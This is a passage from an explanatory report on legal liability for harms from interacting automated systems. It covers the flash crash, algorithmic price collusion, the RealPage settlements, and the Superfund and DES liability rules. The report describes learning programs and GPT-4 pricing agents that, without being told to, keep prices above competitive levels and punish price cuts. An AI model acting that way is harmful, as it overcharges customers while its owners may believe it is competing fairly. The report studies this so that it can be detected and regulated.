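The amount he owed did not depend on that share either. He had to give up $12.9 million, his total profits from three spoofing techniques over about five years, and pay a penalty of twice that amount. Nobody had to work out what investors lost on 6 May. Even these sums may have been hard to collect, since The National reported that Sarao had lost most of his earnings to fraudsters. A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail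 for spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in jail.

Several people doubted that Sarao had caused the crash. Fortune (2016) reported that the British judge in his extradition case shared this doubt, but added that the day of the crash was only one of 400 trading days covered by the charges. FindKnowDo's legal commentary *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* argues that Sarao spoofed so habitually that his spoofing on 6 May cannot have caused the crash.

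This argument would clear everyone else too. The mutual fund company had made an equally large sale before without a crash, and the high-frequency traders were behaving much as they had all week. An interaction harm can occur when several familiar kinds of conduct coincide for the first time.

### Who caused the crash?

A court usually starts with the *but-for test*: would the harm have happened without the defendant's conduct? The mutual fund company would probably fail to escape liability on this ground. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term investors who were selling E-minis sold more than 80,000 in total, while those who were buying took only about 50,000. Without the company's 35,000, the sales would have come to about 45,000, and there would have been enough buyers. (Some of them may have bought only because the price was falling, so the comparison is rough.)

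In a negligence case, the victim would also have to show that the loss would not have happened if the company had been careful. The victim could point to the company's earlier sale, in which it sold as many contracts more slowly. The company could reply that its selling was not enough to cause a crash by itself, because its program sold 40,000 contracts after the pause without stopping the recovery. But the victim would only have to show that the selling was necessary for the crash.

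The same test works badly for the high-frequency traders. If any one of the 16 had not traded that day, the others could have done most of its trading, so each can plausibly claim that the crash would have happened anyway. It is also unclear what would have happened if none of them had traded. Their trading with one another sped up the mutual fund company's program, but they were also among the first buyers of what it sold, and without them the price might have dropped sooner. Other firms might have bought more if they had not seen Sarao's false orders, but nobody can say how much more.

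Legal scholars have long known that the but-for test can fail when there are several injurers. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* describes a case in which two people act carelessly and either act alone would have caused all the harm. Each can truthfully say the harm would have happened without him, so neither would be liable under the test.

In such cases, some American courts have asked whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in causing the harm. The mutual fund company's sale would almost certainly count. Sarao's orders might, since for over two hours they made up at least a fifth of the sell orders on display. A jury could reasonably decide either way about the high-frequency traders, who together accounted for about a third of the volume during the first few minutes of the steep fall, or roughly 2% each.

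That uncertainty also matters before the accident. A firm deciding whether to pay for a safeguard needs a rough estimate of how much it would save in damages, and the word "substantial" is too vague to provide one.

### Why sharing the loss weakens the incentive

If a court divided the loss among all the firms without measuring each one's contribution, the victims would get their money, but the firms might not take enough care. Bengt Holmstrom studied the same problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Nobody can see how hard each member of a team works, so pay can depend only on what the whole team produces. He proved that if the members always divide exactly what they produce, no way of dividing it will lead all of them to work as hard as would be best for the team.

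The reason is that a member who slacks gets the whole benefit but shares the lost output with everyone else, as Rasmusen (1987) explains in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*. Border (2004) sets out the mathematics in *Moral hazard in teams*. Let *x* be the value of the team's output and *sᵢ(x)* the pay of member *i*. At the best level of effort, a little more work from any member would cost him exactly as much as it added to output. To make him work that hard, his pay must rise by a full dollar whenever output rises by a dollar, so *sᵢ′(x)* = 1 for every member. But if their pay always adds up to *x*, each extra dollar of output provides only one dollar for all of them. Border notes that this short argument covers only pay that varies smoothly with output, and he gives a longer proof that also covers pay with sudden jumps.

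Liability has the same structure, except that there is a loss to divide instead of a product. Suppose ten firms' programs interact and cause a loss of $100. Each firm could spend $1 on a precaution that would cut the total loss by $5. If all ten did so, they would spend $10 in total and the loss would fall to $50.

If a court divides the loss equally, however, a firm that spends $1 reduces its own damages by only $0.50. So none of the ten firms spends the dollar, and each pays $10 in damages. Each would be better off if all ten took the precaution, since it would then pay $5 in damages plus $1 for the precaution, or $6 in total. But if the other nine took it, a firm that skipped it would pay only $5.50.

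The problem gets worse as the number of firms rises. With four firms, each would save $1.25 by spending $1, so all of them would do it. About 250 firms traded E-minis between 2:00 and 3:00 on the day of the crash, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. If they had expected to share the loss equally, each would have had reason to buy only precautions that prevented more than $250 of harm per dollar spent.

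When precautions are expensive, shared liability fails to motivate them with far fewer parties. *Tortfest* (Dillbary 2013) describes four bystanders, any of whom could spend $60 to prevent an expected harm of $100. Each expects to pay only $25 if the harm occurs, so on the standard argument nobody helps.

Dividing the loss unequally doesn't solve the problem. In the ten-firm example, the $1 precaution is worth buying only for a firm that bears more than a fifth of the loss, and at most four firms can bear that much at once. A court could instead charge each firm the $5 that its own failure added to the loss, which would make the precaution worth buying for every firm. But the court would have to know how much each firm had added, and nobody knew that in the flash crash.

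Rasmusen found an exception to Holmstrom's theorem for people who strongly dislike risk. If output falls short, the team picks one member at random, takes a large sum from him and shares it among the others. This threat can keep everyone working if the members have enough to lose or dislike risk enough. The lottery is less likely to work on a large company that cares mainly about its average costs. If a court drew lots to decide which of the ten firms would pay the whole loss, a firm that spent $1 would have a one-in-ten chance of saving $5, still worth only $0.50 on average.

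### Charging every firm the whole loss

Holmstrom's own solution was to stop requiring that pay add up to output. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed sum if the team produces as much as it should, and nothing if it produces any less. The simplest equivalent in liability is to charge every firm the whole loss. Each of the ten firms would then save $5 by spending $1, so all of them would take the precaution. The loss would fall to $50, but each firm would owe $50, and the court would collect $500. (Joint and several liability does not have this effect, because the victim cannot recover more than the loss in total.)

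Someone has to receive the extra $450. Rasmusen points out that an outsider who collects money when a team fails has an interest in making it fail. If the extra money went to the victims of a market crash, some traders could profit from being victims and might even help cause one. It would be safer for the government to keep the extra money.

Firms would also have too much reason to leave the market. Suppose a careful firm makes $20 from trading, before paying for the precaution, and adds only $5 to the loss. Its trading is worth having, since it produces a net gain of $14. But the firm would stop trading if it expected to owe $50.

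*Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (Cooter and Porat, 2007) proposed a way to avoid these large payments. Each party would pay only the amount by which the total harm exceeded the best achievable total, taking the cost of precautions into account. In the example, that total is $50. If every firm takes the precaution, there is no excess and nobody pays. If one firm skips it, the loss is $55 and all ten firms owe $5 each, so the firm that skipped it saves $1 but owes $5.

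The paper's example is air pollution. An environmental agency would set a target for clean air and make each factory liable for all the pollution above it. The factories would then have a reason to meet the target, and the agency would not need to monitor them individually.

The rule is clever, but it makes the nine careful firms pay for the tenth firm's lapse and gives the victims nothing for the first $50 of their loss. The agency also has to know where to set the target. It can measure air pollution every day and learn from experience, but market crashes are rare. Nobody knows how much harm to expect from a market full of well-designed trading programs, so the regulator would again have to forecast it.

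### Negligence and the right precaution

A negligence rule can also give the ten firms enough incentive without ever collecting more than the loss. Suppose a court decides that each firm should have taken the $1 precaution, and divides the loss among those that did not. If nine firms took it, the tenth would owe the whole $55. If none did, each would owe $10, and any one of them could have avoided paying by spending $1. Each firm therefore does best to take the precaution whatever the others do. This holds even if the court charges a careless firm only for the $5 of harm its carelessness added. The rule works because the court looks at what each firm did, which Holmstrom assumed nobody could observe. But if all the firms are careful, the victims bear the remaining $50.

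The court also has to know which precaution each firm should have taken. This would have been fairly easy in the mutual fund company's case, because the company could have set its program to stop or slow down if the price fell too far. It had used programs that took account of price before, and it already had a reason to use one here, since it received less for each contract as the price fell. The prospect of paying for other people's losses as well might have been enough to persuade it, without any regulator having to foresee the crash.

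It is much harder to say what the firms dealing in individual shares should have done. Pausing a program when prices look wrong is probably a careful choice for one firm, but on 6 May many firms paused at about the same time, and the shares they had been trading ran out of buyers. Yet when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for everyone at once, the fall stopped. The right precaution for each firm therefore depended on what the others would do, and none of them could see the others' settings.

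A court could study all this after the crash, but a firm choosing its settings the day before would have had to guess how the other programs would behave and what a judge would later think reasonable. Kolstad and colleagues' model suggests that firms this uncertain about the legal standard will take too little care.

The SEC and the exchanges responded with a new rule instead of waiting for the courts. If the price of a share moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop across the country for five minutes. The rule began as a trial and by September 2010 covered the S&P 500, many smaller companies and some funds. Like a cap on overbooking at the clinic, it did not require anyone to predict which programs would interact badly. No trading firm could have taken this precaution alone, however much it stood to pay in damages.

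## Pricing algorithms: harm without a wrongdoer

Programs that set prices for competing sellers can do harm by reacting to one another. This harm is harder to notice than the flash crash, because customers see only an ordinary price that is somewhat too high. *Algorithmic collusion* occurs when learning programs keep prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to do so. Some economists use the term only if the programs also punish price cuts. The competitive level is the price that results when each seller picks its most profitable price given what the others charge now, without considering how they will react later. The sellers may have made no agreement and broken no rule. They also profit from the harm, so they have little reason of their own to prevent it.

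### Why undercutting stops paying

In an invented example, two petrol stations each earn $100 a day at a high price. A station that undercuts the other earns $150 a day until its rival responds, and then both earn $60 a day for five days before prices recover. If the rival responds the next day, the undercutter gains $50 and then loses $200. If the rival takes a week, the undercutter gains $350 and then loses $200, so the price cut is profitable. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains that pricing software makes the quick response more likely because it can watch competitors constantly. The stations can keep prices high without communicating if each learns from experience that undercutting loses money.

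Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs would learn this by themselves. They used Q-learning, a simple form of machine learning in which a program keeps a table of estimates, *Q(s, a)*, of how much profit will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. In their main experiment, two sellers competed, the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, and the action was one of 15 possible prices. After each period, the program revised one estimate:

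*Q(s, a)* ← (1 − *α*) *Q(s, a)* + *α* [*π* + *δ* max *Q(s′, a′)*]

Here *π* is the profit the program has just made, *s′* is the new situation, *α* sets how fast it learns, and *δ* is the weight it gives to future profits. The last term matters most for collusion. If a price cut leads the rival to charge a low price too, the best profit the program can then make is low, so it lowers its estimate of the cut's value. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

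On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the profit of a monopolist that owned all the sellers, the two programs' profits averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions. The average was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices could also mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. When both had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, the rival cut its own price to about 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, and in more than 95% of cases the program that was forced to cut its price ended up worse off. When the researchers set the programs to give much less weight to future profits, the average fell from 85% to 16%. The high prices therefore seem to have depended on the threat of retaliation.

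The experiment's main weakness as a guide to real markets was how long the programs took to stabilize. They typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods, which would take years even if they changed prices every few minutes.

### German petrol stations

Germany requires petrol stations to report every price change in real time, which gives researchers an unusually complete record and pricing software plenty of data to learn from. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used this record to measure what happened after such software became widely available in 2017.

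Stations do not announce that they have bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. Adopters may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers. To allow for this, they relied on the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, which probably reflects a head-office decision rather than local conditions.

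In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, put the increase at almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Stations without local competitors had no such increase. Better demand forecasts should have helped those stations too, so the more likely explanation is that the software weakened competition. An earlier version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

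This is what one would expect from programs that had learned to retaliate. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not see the software or tell whether competing stations had bought the same product. They knew of no direct evidence that any station or software firm had behaved anticompetitively.

### Language models that set prices

Large language models are already trained, so they don't need years of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two pricing agents based on GPT-4 into much the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, kept notes for itself, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

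The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, for 300 periods per run. In one set they repeated that the agent should protect profit, and in the other they noted that a lower price usually sells more. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents with the first set may have charged more to avoid price wars, since they wrote about avoiding them more often in their notes. When the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding a price war into an agent's notes, the agent charged more.

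The GPT-4 result also held for a newer model. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first instructions. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

A careful merchant has no obvious way to deal with this. Economic theory predicts that sellers who care less about the future will collude less, so Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, but prices hardly changed. A merchant might also ask the model whether it would collude, but when the researchers asked ChatGPT, it answered that it would not. Merchants could therefore all act in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

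### High prices without retaliation

Recent work disputes whether retaliation is necessary for high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies programs that estimate how demand depends on price and then set the price that the estimate implies is best. These programs can't punish a rival, but they can still settle on high prices because their model of demand is wrong. Calvano and colleagues had mentioned that this can happen when a program ignores its competitors. If two sellers happen to raise their prices together, each keeps most of its customers. The program then underestimates how sensitive customers are to price and raises its price again.

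In the simulated market for AI services in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026), consumers were also worse off than in the competitive benchmark, but the paper warns that this does not prove strategic collusion. The literature review in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that a program's design largely determines whether it prices competitively. It also notes that most studies cover only two sellers, although theory and laboratory experiments with people both indicate that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows. The evidence is therefore strongest for small local markets like the German ones, and much weaker for a market with dozens of sellers.

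### Why there may be no violation

Competition law mostly targets agreements. If two gas station owners agree to fix a price, they break the law even if the scheme fails. If each just watches the other's posted price and decides that cutting their own would be unprofitable, economists call it *tacit collusion*, and it is generally legal. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not violate competition statutes in most jurisdictions, even if prices then rise.

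The law has practical reasons for this rule. High prices can result from costs or demand, so it is hard to prove that collusion caused them. Authorities also can't inspect the pricing rule a station owner has in mind, so they look for meetings and messages. Learning programs produce neither, and those in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues left "no trace whatever of concerted action".

Prosecutors have begun to press companies to understand their pricing software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in May 2026 that a company cannot claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if no one there understands how its pricing technology works. That may persuade firms to examine their software, but a company that understood its program perfectly might still have made no agreement with its competitors.

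Negligence law would not obviously help. The scheduler at the clinic did something its owner would have wanted to prevent, but a pricing program that learns to keep prices high is doing what its owner bought it for. To find that owner negligent, a court would have to say that a reasonable seller should have aimed for less profit.

### RealPage: a supplier in the middle

Renters in the United States had stronger grounds for a claim because their landlords used the same software company. In late 2022 and early 2023, they brought class actions against RealPage, a Texas firm, and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers. Their central allegation was that RealPage's software enabled landlords to collude to raise rents (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

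A claim that competitors colluded through a shared pricing supplier resembles what lawyers call a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy, with the supplier as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. Even if the competitors never speak to one another, a court may be able to find an agreement through the supplier if each competitor gives it data and receives prices based on everyone's data. Two petrol stations that use separately developed pricing programs have no such hub, even if their customers lose just as much.

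The court approved settlements in October 2026. They create a fund of $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. People who rented directly from an owner or manager of a property licensed for the software between October 2018 and November 2025 can claim a share. About 40 landlords and property managers are paying for the settlements and have agreed to change their business practices. RealPage is not among them, although its role as their shared supplier helped the renters to allege a conspiracy.

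State and local governments brought their own cases. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Brown (2026) reported in *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case* that the District of Columbia obtained $1.4 million from two landlords, who also agreed to change how they set rents. The District later reached deals worth $9.3 million with two more landlords, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

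The companies in the class settlement deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. The two sides agreed to $360 million to avoid a trial, so the amount doesn't measure how much the software raised rents or establish whether it raised them at all.

### Would strict liability close the gap?

A legislature could make sellers pay for overcharges caused by their pricing programs, whether or not the sellers had agreed on prices. In some ways this would be easier than assigning blame for the flash crash. In the German towns with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software, so neither station could argue that the increase would have happened without its own adoption. Each seller could also refund its own customers, which avoids the weak incentives that come from sharing a loss.

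If the court knew the competitive price, the refund would work well. In the simulated market that Fish and colleagues used, each unit costs 1 to make and the competitive price is 1.47. A seller that charged 1.79 would have to refund 0.32 and would keep 0.47 per unit, the same as if it had charged 1.47. Because it would sell fewer units at 1.79, it would earn more by charging 1.47 from the start.

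The researchers can calculate the competitive price of 1.47 only because they wrote the demand formula themselves. A court would have to estimate the competitive price, and a small error can greatly change the calculated loss. Suppose a landlord charges $2,000 a month for each of 10,000 apartments. The tenants lose $12 million a year if the competitive rent is $1,900, $6 million if it is $1,950, and nothing if it is $2,000.

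The German research shows how uncertain such estimates can be even with excellent data. The 2021 version classified about 30% of stations as adopters and found that adoption raised margins by about 9%. The later version, which Clark and Ershov summarise, put these figures at about 20% and 15%. Better methods may well explain the change, but if the second estimate is right, a court that had relied on the first would have set damages much too low. Both estimates also depend on comparing adopters with other stations, which will be impossible if every station buys the software.

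A court would also have to decide which price to compare the software's price with. Two human station owners may already have been charging more than the textbook competitive price, and the software would not have caused that part of the overcharge. The software may also benefit customers in some ways. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, notes evidence that pricing programs make rents follow the market more closely, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. If a landlord's program raises rents in a boom, a court would have to separate the increase due to weaker competition from the increase that any well-informed landlord would have made.

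To avoid liability, sellers would have to guess what price a court would later consider competitive. An agency could remove the uncertainty by publishing that price, but then it would be controlling prices, which requires far more knowledge of each market than most regulators have. Insurance would not supply that knowledge, and if an insurer fully covered a seller without being able to see how the pricing program behaved, the seller would keep the extra revenue from high prices.

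Many customers would never sue anyway, because each loses so little. The 2021 version put the average price increase from adoption at 0.6 cents a litre, or 24 cents on a 40-litre tank. Class actions help with small losses like these, but only if someone notices the losses.

Examining the programs may be more practical than calculating the harm. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities can obtain a program and run it in a simulated copy of the market, which they could never do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov suggest testing programs this way before they go into use and flagging any that retaliate against price cuts. Such a test would miss programs that reach high prices by misestimating demand, and it could miss programs that collude only with familiar partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit measure dropped from 85% to about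 20% before climbing again.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses a different rule that would require sellers to use learning methods that provably arrive at competitive prices. A regulator would need to know which methods have this property, but not the right price of petrol in any particular town. Few sellers would choose such a method voluntarily if their competitors' programs were keeping prices high.

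## Hazardous waste and a harmful drug: dividing liability among many contributors

In 1980, Congress passed the Superfund law, under which any company that sent waste to a polluted site might have to pay for cleaning up the whole site. The same year, the Supreme Court of California allowed the daughters of women who had taken the drug DES to collect from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Under both rules, a victim can recover without proving how much of the loss each party caused, which nobody could establish for the flash crash.

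### Superfund: any contributor may owe the whole cost

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs Superfund, a programme that followed the discovery of toxic sites such as Love Canal in New York, where people living on top of a former chemical dump developed cancer and other illnesses. EPA's *Superfund Liability* lists four groups that may have to pay: a site's current owners and operators, those who owned or ran it when the waste arrived, the producers of the waste, and transporters who chose the site.

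Their liability is strict, so following normal industry practice is no defence. It is also retroactive, covering waste dumped before the law existed. Courts usually make it joint and several, so the EPA can collect the full cost from one company. To avoid this, the company must prove that the harm is divisible and that there is a reasonable basis for dividing it, according to the summary of a 1986 ruling in Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Miami Drum Services, Inc* (1987). The government does not have to show that a company's own waste escaped. The EPA says it need only find waste of the same type at a site where there was a leak or a threat of one.

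A company that has paid more than its share can sue the others for *contribution*, and the court divides the cost using whatever factors it considers fair. The part that bankrupt or missing parties would have owed is called the *orphan share*. The EPA can charge this share to the solvent parties, but its *Incentives for Negotiating Superfund Settlements* explains that the agency may waive some or all of it for those who agree to do the cleanup. A federal trust fund pays the waived amount.

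In 2009, the US Supreme Court made it easier for a company to limit what it owes, ruling 8–1 for the companies in *Burlington Northern and Santa Fe Railway Company, et al. v. United States* (SCOTUSblog). The law firm Goodwin called the decision a stark shift away from joint and several liability in *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009). A company could now limit its liability to its own share of the harm with a reasoned estimate of that share, and the government had to absorb a large orphan share.

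### When the largest contributor is insolvent

Suppose A, B and C cause 50%, 30% and 20% of a $100 million loss, and A has no money. Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, B and C must also cover A's share. The table assumes that B and C divide the total in proportion to their own contributions.

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
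|---|---|---|
| A pays | $0 | $0 |
| B pays | $30 million | $60 million |
| C pays | $20 million | $40 million |
| Victims recover | $50 million | $100 million |

Joint and several liability makes B and C pay twice their shares of the loss. That seems harsh, but several liability leaves $50 million of the loss with victims who contributed nothing to it.

The table also assumes that the victims can prove their case against everyone. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, a survey of the economics of the two rules, consider a victim with a $100 claim and an independent 50% chance of winning against each of two solvent defendants. Under several liability, the victim expects to collect $50. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100 by winning against either defendant, and so expects $75.

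Small contributors pay a disproportionate share of the extra money. If one defendant did 25% of the harm and the other 75%, they expect to pay $31.25 and $43.75 respectively, because either might lose alone and owe everything. The smaller contributor did a third as much harm as the larger one but expects to pay more than 70% as much. A small firm whose AI system interacts with a large company's would have reason to worry about this.

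Independent verdicts also make settlement harder. Suppose the two defendants are equally at fault, so each expects to lose $37.50 at trial, and the victim offers to settle with each for that amount. If one accepts, the claim against the other falls to $62.50, and the other refuses the offer because it now expects to lose only $31.25 at trial. When the verdicts are certain to match, joint and several liability encourages settlement, at least if litigation is cheap. Verdicts about interacting AI systems could easily differ, since each would depend partly on one firm's own settings and records.

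### How the rules change care

Kornhauser and Revesz's main model concerns two firms that dump waste in the same landfill, where each extra tonne does more damage than the one before. For example, the damage in thousands of dollars might be the square of the total number of tonnes, with the firms dividing it in proportion to how much they dump. If each firm dumps 10 tonnes, the damage is $400,000 and each firm's share is $200,000. If one firm then dumps an eleventh tonne, the damage rises by $41,000 to $441,000. That firm's share rises by only $31,000, and the other firm pays the remaining $10,000. Both firms therefore have a reason to dump too much.

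If both firms can pay, joint and several liability does not correct this under strict liability, because contribution returns each firm to its own share. It does help under negligence. Suppose the law allows each firm 10 tonnes and only one exceeds the limit. The careless firm owes the whole $41,000 of extra damage under joint and several liability, but only its proportion, about $21,000, under several liability, where the victim cannot recover the rest from the careful firm.

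The comparison changes under strict liability if one firm has no money. That firm has no financial reason to limit its dumping, but for simplicity this example keeps it at 10 tonnes. If the other firm is rich, joint and several liability gives it the right incentive, because an eleventh tonne would cost it the full $41,000. Under several liability, it would pay only $31,000.

Now suppose the other firm has just $300,000. Under several liability, it can pay its $200,000 share, so an eleventh tonne still costs it $31,000. Under joint and several liability, it already owes $400,000 and will lose everything it has, so the eleventh tonne costs it nothing. It would save money only by cutting its dumping below about 7 tonnes, and it may prefer to dump as much as it likes. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, in which one firm's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent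 too.

They conclude that neither rule is always better. Joint and several liability works well when the remaining firms are rich enough to cover the share of those that can't pay, and several liability can work better when the remaining firms have moderate assets. If the defendants include a large developer, joint and several liability could make that developer more careful. If they are all small deployers, the same rule could remove whatever incentive they had to take care, unless they carried enough insurance.

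### What it costs to divide a loss

Settling who owes what can be expensive, as Superfund shows. For *Legal Expenses for Cleanup-Related Activities of Major U.S. Corporations* (1994), the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, surveyed 1,000 of the largest American corporations. Of the 666 that replied, 367 were involved at Superfund sites. Since 1987, these companies had spent a median of $1.5 million each, about a third of it on legal expenses. Legal expenses were a median of 46% of spending for companies with only very small contributions, compared with 28% for companies with major responsibility at three or more sites.

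The companies most often attributed high legal costs to dividing the cleanup bill among themselves. About 71% had been in lawsuits with other companies over contributions, and 35% had taken legal action over insurance cover. For Superfund as a whole, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put transaction costs at 27% of all federal and private spending. Joint and several liability lets the government collect without first dividing the loss, but the defendants still have to divide it afterwards.

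In the GAO survey, 72% of companies said that reliable data on who had sent what to a site reduced their legal costs moderately or greatly. But such data existed at only 170 of the 570 sites that the companies described in detail.

The number of new lawsuits each year fell by almost half between 1994 and 2007, according to GAO's *Superfund* (2009). There were fewer sites left to clean up, the EPA encouraged settlements, and earlier rulings had resolved many doubts about the law. Cases settled before filing spent a median of about three months in court, compared with nearly 16 months for other cases. Cleanup can take decades, so lawsuits explain only part of the delay. More than 500 sites were still under investigation in June 2026, according to NGWA's *EPA announces new Superfund cleanup initiative to prioritize faster remediation* (2026).

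The law has nevertheless secured $52.5 billion from private parties since 1980, according to EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*. This includes $44.2 billion in commitments to clean up sites and $8.3 billion in repayments to the agency. Private parties seem to have borne a large part of all cleanup costs, though not clearly most of them. GAO valued the results of enforcement up to 2007 at about $30 billion, while the trust fund had received about $42 billion, and the two figures overlap. GAO also could not tell how many sites had nobody able to pay, because EPA's data were too limited.

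None of this shows that liability made companies more careful. CBO estimated that 70% of Superfund liability could come from actions before 1981 and 95% from actions before 1987. The Superfund law passed at the end of 1980, so it could not deter what companies had already done. Retroactive liability mainly raised money. CBO calculated that ending liability for actions before 1987 could have added $1.6 billion a year to the federal government's cleanup costs.

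### DES: paying by market share

Doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic form of oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters born after these pregnancies developed cancer at least 10 or 12 years after exposure. By then, they usually could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. Judith Sindell, who had a malignant bladder tumour, sued 11 of the roughly 200 manufacturers.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California first considered an earlier case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards a man and one had hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court had held each hunter liable unless he could prove that it wasn't his. This approach would not work for DES, because only five manufacturers were before the court and quite possibly none of them had made the pills in question. The court also refused to hold the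 whole industry jointly responsible, noting that there were too many manufacturers and that federal drug regulators had shaped the industry's safety standards.

Instead, the court adopted *market-share liability*. If the victim sues companies that together made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each must pay a portion of the damages equal to its market share unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

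In a hypothetical example, DES injures 1,000 people, each of whom loses $1 million, and one company made 10% of the pills. If each injury could be traced to a manufacturer, the company would owe $1 million to each of about 100 victims. Under market-share liability, it owes $100,000 to each of the 1,000, so its total liability is about $100 million in both cases.

Three of the seven judges dissented. Justice Richardson objected that a company could have to pay a victim whom it very probably had not harmed, and that the majority never said how large a "substantial" share was. He was right that this could happen in an individual case, but a company's overpayments to people it did not harm should roughly balance its underpayments to those it did. The balance depends on having many similar cases and a fairly accurate measure of each company's sales.

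Market-share liability also requires similar products. If the company in the example had made its pills safer, its liability would have fallen by only a tenth of the harm it prevented, the same weak incentive that ten trading firms have when they share a loss equally. This was less of a problem for DES because all the manufacturers used the same formula, although each could still have tested the drug, warned doctors or sold less of it. AI developers can do much more to make their own systems safer, and market-share liability would give them little reward for doing so.

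### Applying the rules to interacting AI systems

Market-share liability could still suit some AI harms. Suppose several companies offer identical copies of a published model, and a criminal uses one copy to deceive pensioners, but nothing shows which company supplied it. If a court decided that the suppliers should be liable at all, it could divide the damages according to each company's share of the model's use, much as in *Sindell*.

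Interaction harms differ because the systems involved may do different jobs. At the overbooked clinic, the assistant company's share of the market for assistants would not help a court decide how much the scheduler's owner should pay. Even a measure that applies to every party can be misleading. Dividing the flash crash loss by trading volume would have charged the high-frequency traders more than three times as much as the mutual fund company, although the company's sale was the easiest contribution to prove necessary. If a harmful combination of systems occurs only once, there are also no other cases in which the errors could balance out.

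Joint and several liability is a better fit because it lets victims collect before anyone has measured each party's contribution. The defendants would still have to measure the contributions to divide the damages among themselves. Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, notes that harm from hazardous waste is indivisible even though each party's actions made it worse. A court can at least count the tonnes that each company sent to a landfill. At the clinic, the waiting room would not have been crowded without both the overbooking and the software update, so there are no obvious percentages to assign. Superfund companies spent heavily on arguing over their shares even when they had quantities to work from.

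Both Superfund and *Sindell* put the burden on defendants to show that they should pay less. The same rule for AI would give a deployer a reason to keep detailed records of what its system did, because it could not clear itself without them. These records could also help insurers and other deployers learn how a harmful interaction happened.

A deployer that might have to pay for its partners would also have a reason to check whether they were careful and insured. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025) describes similar checks in Superfund's exemptions. To be exempt, a buyer of polluted land must hire a professional to investigate its history before the purchase. A company that sends scrap for recycling must take reasonable care to find out whether the receiving plant obeys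 environmental law. Such checks are practical for a land purchase or a long-term contract, but much less so for an AI agent that deals briefly with hundreds of unfamiliar systems a day.

Some firms will avoid work that could make them liable. Congress created these exemptions partly because fear of liability was discouraging people from recycling scrap and redeveloping polluted land. In 1986 it also protected the contractors who clean up Superfund sites, because of concerns that they would refuse the work. A security firm asked to separate two malfunctioning AI systems might hesitate for the same reason.

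Avoidance could also change which firms deal with each other. A wealthy deployer has the most to lose from joint and several liability, so it may refuse to connect its systems to those of risky partners. Risky deployers may also avoid wealthy ones, who would insist on inspections and whose money would make a lawsuit more worthwhile. The most dangerous interactions might then occur among firms with too little money to pay for the harm under either rule.

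## Texas oil and gas wells: compulsory insurance against insolvency

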